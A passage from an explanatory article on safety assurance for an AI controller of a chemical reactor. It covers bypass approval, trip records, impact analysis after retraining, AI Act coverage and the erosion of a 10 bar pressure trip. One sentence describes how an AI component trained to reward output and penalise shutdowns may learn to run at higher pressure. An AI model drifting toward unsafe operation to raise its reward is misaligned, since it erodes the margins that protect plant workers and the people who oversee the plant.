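A bypass therefore needs an end time, a visible warning in the control room and the approval of someone not responsible for production. It also needs a substitute for the missing protection, and the safest is to keep the feed closed. If production has to continue, the old controller could take over, with an operator watching the pressure and ready to close the feed. A key switch can enforce part of this by disconnecting the AI component whenever the trip is in bypass.

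Staff should record every trip and every near miss, including each time the pressure passes 8 bar and an operator deals with it. A useful record includes the pressure over time, the AI component's commands, its software version and what each safeguard did. These records provide the count for the demand claim. They can also show that a valve is closing more slowly each year, before it becomes too slow to meet the timing claim. A real trip can replace a proof test if the record shows that every part worked.

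### When the AI component changes

Retraining the AI component doesn't change the trip's failure rate, so much of the assurance case remains valid, but the demand claim is no longer valid because its operating record comes from the old model. IET advises an impact analysis for every modification, as IEC 61508 requires, and suggests automated tests of the changed model against the original pass criteria. It also suggests including a data scientist in the hazard analysis because they may recognise kinds of failure that the others don't know.

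For the reactor, the analysis has to answer three questions:

- Could the new model start overpressures more often?
- Could it run the plant in conditions for which nobody sized the relief valve or checked the 10 bar limit?
- Could it cause a hazard that the trip doesn't cover?

If the answers are satisfactory, the owners can restart the count under the new version and keep the old model ready in case the count is too high. This method doesn't work for an AI component that keeps learning while it runs, because no single date separates one model from the next. Winther and Fredriksen would allow such a component behind an independent trip. Its owners would still have to set fixed limits on its operation and judge the demand rate from recent months rather than the whole record.

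An update can also bring a system under the AI Act's high-risk rules. If a system is on the market before those rules start to apply, they generally cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A company that installs an AI controller in 2027 could therefore come under the rules when it replaces the model in 2029.

### How protection decays

Each needless trip shuts the reactor down and ruins a batch. Suppose a faulty switch causes three needless trips a year. If the AI component starts 0.2 overpressures a year and operators stop nine in ten, only 0.02 a year reach the trip, or one every 50 years. There are then 150 needless trips for every real one, and most staff will never see a real one. They may reasonably come to regard the trip as a nuisance.

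Somebody may then propose raising the limit from 10 to 12 bar. By the earlier calculation, this would raise the peak pressure from 13.2 to 15.2 bar, which is above the point where the relief valve opens. The timing claim would then be false, although the plant would seem to run better. If the AI component's training rewards output and penalises shutdowns, later versions may also learn to run at higher pressure. The needless trips could then return, along with calls to raise the limit again.

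The other common response is to switch the safeguard off or delay it. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, its software suppressed braking for a second before the crash in Tempe.

The owners should remove the cause of the needless trips. They could replace the faulty switch, or install three switches and close the feed when any two open. A single faulty switch then cannot stop production or prevent a trip, though a shared cause can still disable all three. If the AI component runs too close to the limit, the owners can give it a lower maximum pressure. Any change to the 10 bar limit should need the same calculation and outside approval as the original setting. An auditor from outside the production team should regularly check the switch against the approved record.
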